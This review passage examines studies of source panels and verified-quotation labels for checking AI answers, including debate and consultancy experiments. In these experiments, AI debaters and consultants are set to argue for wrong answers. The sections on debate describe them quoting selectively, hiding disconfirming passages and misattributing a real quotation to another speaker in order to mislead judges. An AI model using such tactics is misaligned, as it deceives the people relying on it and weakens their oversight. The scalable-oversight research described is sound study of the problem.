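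Twenty-six NASA researchers used PaperTrail for one writing task and a simpler interface for another. In each task, they edited a model-written draft about four papers on Mars exploration. The simpler interface also showed the exact source text when someone clicked a highlighted sentence, so the experiment compares two ways of displaying sources and can't measure the effect of adding source text.

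Trust in the model averaged 3.68 out of 7 with PaperTrail and 4.22 with the simpler display. Participants changed the draft about as much with either display. On a scale where 1 means an unchanged draft, the edited drafts scored 0.75 with PaperTrail and 0.73 without it.

The researchers interpret this as a gap between trust and behaviour. That may be right, but the amount of editing is a poor measure of how well people checked. Someone who verified every claim and found no problems would leave the draft alone, as would someone who read nothing. The researchers did not count the errors left in the drafts. The conditions also discouraged checking, because the researchers suggested 20 minutes per task and PaperTrail took about 90 seconds to answer a new question. One participant said they relied on the AI more because of the time limit. Participants rated PaperTrail as harder to use, and some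 found it cluttered.

Kambhamettu, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution Gradients*, had more encouraging results with a display that reveals evidence in stages. The reader clicks a sentence and sees its separate claims, then the number of excerpts that support or contradict each claim, then the excerpts. Another click opens the paper at the highlighted passage. If an excerpt cites an earlier study, the reader can see excerpts from that study too.

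Fifteen students, most of them working towards doctorates, spent ten minutes reviewing the evidence for a claim with this display and ten minutes on a different claim with a tool for asking questions about papers. They then rewrote each claim from memory to reflect what they had read. A grader who didn't know which tool they had used scored the rewritten claims for faithfulness to the evidence, giving an average of 4.00 to those reviewed with the display and 2.87 to those reviewed with the other tool. The students answered 51% of questions about the evidence correctly with the display and 17% without it, but the researchers had chosen those questions by looking through their own display, which gave it an advantage.

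The students learned more from the sources, but that doesn't show they caught more errors. Both tools gave access to the same papers, and the new display combined several features, so the experiment can't show how much the excerpts contributed.

GPT-5.1 extracted the excerpts for the display, but some were not verbatim, so the software had trouble finding them in the papers. Giving the model the full text and asking again for exact excerpts reduced the problem. Readers who compare an answer with a source panel will assume that the panel shows the source's own words. If a model wrote the panel, they may be comparing the answer with another altered version of the source. Irons and colleagues avoided this risk in their passage condition by using ordinary search software to select paragraphs from the article.

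### Why the results differ

Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, distinguish between doubting an answer, checking it and relying on it. All 18 studies they compare examine reliance, but only six examine checking and two examine doubt. They argue that sources make an answer easier to check, while an explanation can make it feel complete without making it easier to evaluate.

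How much effort checking takes seems to explain a good deal of the difference in how often people opened sources:

| Study | Where the source text was | Participants' task | How often they opened it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | On another web page | Answer a factual question | At least one source 22–28% of the time |
| Warren and colleagues | In boxes in the same window | Decide whether to use a verdict | 64% of people opened both documents every time |
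| Kambhamettu and colleagues | In a panel that opened at the passage | Review the evidence for a claim | A median of 20 times in ten minutes |

All three rates are far above the roughly 1% of visits on which Google users click a source in an AI Overview. But the experiments differed in their tasks as well as in how easily people could reach the source text. Kim and colleagues' participants only needed an answer, while the students had to study the evidence. Warren and colleagues report that an earlier experiment with medical questions had a click rate of only about 7%, so an important subject does not by itself make people follow links. None of these experiments kept the task and sources the same while varying only whether the text was visible, one click away or on another site.

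Instructions also affect how people use the evidence. In early trials, Warren and colleagues found that people concentrated on the documents and ignored the AI's output because they were asked only whether the claim was true. The researchers then asked whether people would use the AI's verdict instead, and added a five-minute limit. Irons and colleagues' participants only had to judge answers, and the researchers counted only those who opened the material. PaperTrail's users also had to produce a piece of writing, which left them less time for checking. Someone using a chatbot at work is probably more like PaperTrail's users than like a participant paid to look for mistakes.

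The quality of the evidence also matters, and most of these experiments kept it high. Irons and colleagues used passages from the right article, and Kim and colleagues vetted their links. A weak search could show a reader three irrelevant paragraphs beside a correct answer, or an accurately quoted passage from an unreliable website beside a false answer. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment in which warnings about sources made people more sceptical of AI in general without reducing the influence of particular false statements. PaperTrail's results were similar, with lower trust but no measurable change in behaviour.

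The effect of expertise is harder to assess, because none of these experiments gave experts and novices the same display and compared how many errors they missed. With PaperTrail, participants with more education were less confident in their edits, a pattern that did not appear with the simpler interface. The researchers excluded anyone who knew the Mars papers well, so even these experienced scientists were reading unfamiliar work. Irons and colleagues chose articles that anyone could follow, and they think professional data curators might be less willing to accept a model's explanation.

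## Debate experiments in which quotations were labelled verified or unverified

Research on debate tests whether people can supervise AI systems that know more than they do, and it provides clear examples of exact quotations that mislead. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had AI models argue about stories that the judges could not read. Software labelled the models' quotations as verified or unverified. Everyone who judged an argument saw the labels, so the experiment can't show how much the labels helped.

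### Judges who could not read the story

The questions came from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset. Each was about a science-fiction story of roughly 7,000 tokens and had two possible answers. In a debate, two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo argued for opposite answers over three rounds, with up to 150 words per argument. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, a single model argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time. It had up to 300 words per round, so judges could see up to 900 words in either condition.

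The models put their quotations inside special tags. Software searched the story for each one, ignoring capitals and punctuation. Human judges saw verified quotations highlighted in green and unverified ones in yellow.

The researchers told judges to trust only verified quotations. The paper includes the instructions for model judges, but doesn't appear to include those for human judges. Under the model judges' instructions, text in ordinary quotation marks without the tags also counts as unverified. This rule addresses a gap in Yeung's blue boxes, which don't stop a model from putting an unchecked quotation in its own prose.

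In the main test, 21 people made 953 judgements. They chose the right answer in 88% of debates and 78% of consultancies. People who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60% of the time. Model judges did worse, choosing the right answer in 76% of debates and 54% of consultancies.

The labels can't explain the ten-point gap between debate and consultancy, because both conditions had them. They also can't fully explain the rise from 60%, which reflects the arguments and the quotations themselves too. Another reason to credit debate is that it also beat consultancy where there was no article to quote from, in six of the nine sets of questions tested by Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. That study used only model judges.

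### What happened when the labels changed

Khan and colleagues also tested how quoting affects the judge's accuracy, using GPT-4 Turbo as both the expert and the judge. The experts were allowed to give only quotations, only arguments, or both. The judge was most accurate with quotations alone and least accurate with arguments alone, because an expert defending the wrong answer could then lie more easily.

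Kenton and colleagues interpret this as a sign that verified quotations contribute more to accuracy than arguments do. That seems right for quotations, but the test can't separate their effect from that of verification, because the version with arguments alone had neither quotations nor labels, and no version had quotations without labels. The result shows that source text helps a judge who can't read the source, but not that marking the text helps. Of the 16 human judges who completed a survey, 81% said they mostly relied on quotes to decide.

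A second test, by Khan and colleagues, came closer to isolating the effect of the labels because it left the words of the debates unchanged. In debates on 150 questions, they either removed the labels or relabelled one side's verified quotations as unverified. Under an early set of instructions, neither change affected the model judge's accuracy. The judge gave unverified quotations as much weight as verified ones.

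The researchers then explained the labels more explicitly and told the judge to consider them while reasoning. Accuracy became high when the wrong side's quotations were labelled unverified, and low when the right side's were. The same label had no effect on one judge and a large effect on another, depending on how clearly the instructions explained it. Their model judges still sometimes trusted unverified quotations despite instructions not to, which the researchers list as a bias. They don't say how often this happened, and the models date from 2023, so current ones may behave differently.

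The quotations in this test were real, so the judge was relying on a false label. A checker that is too strict could mislead a judge in the same way in practice. Kenton and colleagues reproduce a debate about whether the cystic duct is the same as the common bile duct, in which one model used an ellipsis to shorten a passage from the article. The software labelled the quotation unverified, although the missing words seem harmless. The label happened to count against the side that was wrong, but an honest debater who quoted in the same way would have lost credit for a genuine quotation.

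Khan and colleagues don't report changing the labels for human judges. Their main experiment is weak evidence of how the labels affect judges, who probably saw few false quotations. The debaters were told that unverified quotations would count against them. GPT-4 Turbo also wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a model that had been told to distrust unverified quotations picked the most persuasive one. A software check may therefore be useful partly because it discourages false quotations before a reader sees them. Other researchers could test the labels' effect on readers by showing people the published transcripts with the labels intact, removed or switched.

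### Verified quotations behind wrong answers

Human judges chose the wrong answer 161 times. The researchers read the transcripts, the judges' explanations and the relevant parts of the stories to find out why. The table shows the main causes as shares of the wrong judgements in each condition, and one judgement can have several causes.

| Cause | Consultancies | Debates |
|---|---|---|
| Judge could not draw out the key evidence | 74% | Does not apply |
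| Honest side chose poor quotations | 13% | 67% |
| Judge misread the transcript or missed key evidence | 11% | 25% |
| Right answer was hard to show with quotations | 5% | 26% |
| Judge trusted the consultant without plausible evidence | 14% | Does not apply |
| Honest side used unverified quotations | 3% | 0% |

The researchers don't list belief in a false quotation as a separate cause, though some cases of misplaced trust in a consultant may have involved it. The usual problem in consultancies was that the consultant quoted passages that seemed to support its answer and avoided those that would have disproved it. A judge who asked for contrary evidence and got none could not easily tell whether none existed or the consultant was hiding it.

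In one story, nobody in a small town has heard of a man called Haron Gorka, because he is a visitor from another star. The consultant had to argue that he was using a false name. It quoted a post office worker and the police, who didn't know him, and ignored a line about "visiting every habitable star system". The judge asked whether Gorka could be an interstellar visitor. The consultant replied that the townspeople's ignorance pointed to a false name, and the judge chose the wrong answer with 55% confidence.

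A label on each quotation can't reveal a passage that the consultant never quoted, just as it couldn't reveal the library review's sentence about school groups.

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) ran a similar experiment with human debaters, who can also quote selectively. The debaters, many from New York University's debate team, argued both sides. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. The interface highlighted certified quotations in yellow, the colour that Khan and colleagues used for unverified ones, so someone who switched between the interfaces without reading the instructions could trust the wrong quotations.

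Judges did worse with a consultant than with two debaters, even though the consultants revealed more of the story (5.8%, compared with 3.5% for the two debaters together). When a consultant argued for the wrong answer, judges accepted it 40% of the time. That is a high error rate for answers that came with verified quotations, although the experiment can't show whether the rate would have been higher without the highlighting.

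Judges were also less well calibrated in consultancies, where their final confidence differed from their accuracy by an average of 17 percentage points, compared with 11 in debates. In both conditions, judges who were at least 90% sure were right less often than they expected, despite the highlighting and the exact wording of verified quotations.

### Real words from the wrong speaker

In a debate, an opponent can supply the missing evidence, but only by quoting the right passage. One question in the experiment by Khan and colleagues was about what an alien called Paul is doing in Tangier. Paul tells the narrator that he is researching a source of meat, and the narrator replies that he himself is scouting for "thrill tourists". The dishonest debater quoted the narrator's reply and attributed it to Paul. The honest debater pointed out the mistake but kept repeating Paul's line about meat and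 never quoted text that showed who was speaking.

The judge leaned towards the wrong answer, with 55% confidence, partly because the dishonest debater's statement was "already fully highlighted as a quote". The judge then wrote, "I trust their word in that quote really being Paul." The highlight verified only the wording, but the judge also took it as support for the attribution.

This is a single case, and the judge's confidence was barely above 50%. But it is direct evidence of a reader reading more into a mark than the software could guarantee.

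If the interface had shown a line or two on either side of each verified quotation, the judge could probably have settled the question without help from either debater. The sentence after the narrator's reply begins "Paul frowned", so Paul could not have been the speaker.

In another debate, the honest debater did supply the context. The question was what a character called Teena did on a hike with her friend Eddie. The dishonest debater quoted Eddie's explanations of nuclear physics and claimed that he gave them on the hike. The honest debater quoted Teena's mother asking Eddie to explain radioisotopes, which showed that the conversation happened at dinner. The judge chose the right answer with 85% confidence. An ordinary chatbot has no opponent to supply missing context unless the developer adds one.

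In feedback sessions, participants in the experiment by Michael and colleagues advised judges to ask the consultant to expand specific quotations and to provide passages from parts of the story the consultant had not covered. A source panel could let readers see both without relying on a consultant.

### How much this resembles using a chatbot

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as a consultancy judge. The comparison fits people who never open a source best, because they too see only the passages the model chose. But the consultants were trying to win and argued for the wrong answer half the time. Most assistants are right more than half the time and aren't instructed to mislead, so the error rates from consultancy probably overstate the risk.

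Kenton and colleagues also studied cases where the consultant argued for the answer it thought was correct, which is closer to ordinary use. On questions with an article, the consultant chose correctly 88% of the time. Across all question types, model judges found it about as convincing when it was wrong as when it was right. In the tasks with an article, the judges could see which quotations the software had verified, but a consultant can quote accurately and still be wrong.

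*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) argues that even if every report is accurate, a debater's framing can affect how the judge interprets it. A rule that each statement must be accurate doesn't control what else the transcript conveys, which helps to explain why exact wording is not enough.

Some newer debate research studies differences in ability that quotations can't represent. Kenton and colleagues object that hiding a text from the judge tests only a gap in information, whereas future AI systems may also reason better than the people supervising them. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) repeats this objection. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) gives the AI debater a calculator that the judge doesn't have. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), the judge sees the problem and a proposed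 answer, and a critic may argue about that answer. These changes make sense for research on supervising advanced AI, but they make the experiments less relevant to how quotations should be displayed.

Chatbot users today can often get the missing information with one click. On the questions with an article, every model judge that Kenton and colleagues tested did best when it could read the whole article. People read much more slowly than models, so designers can't expect them to read a whole article for every answer.
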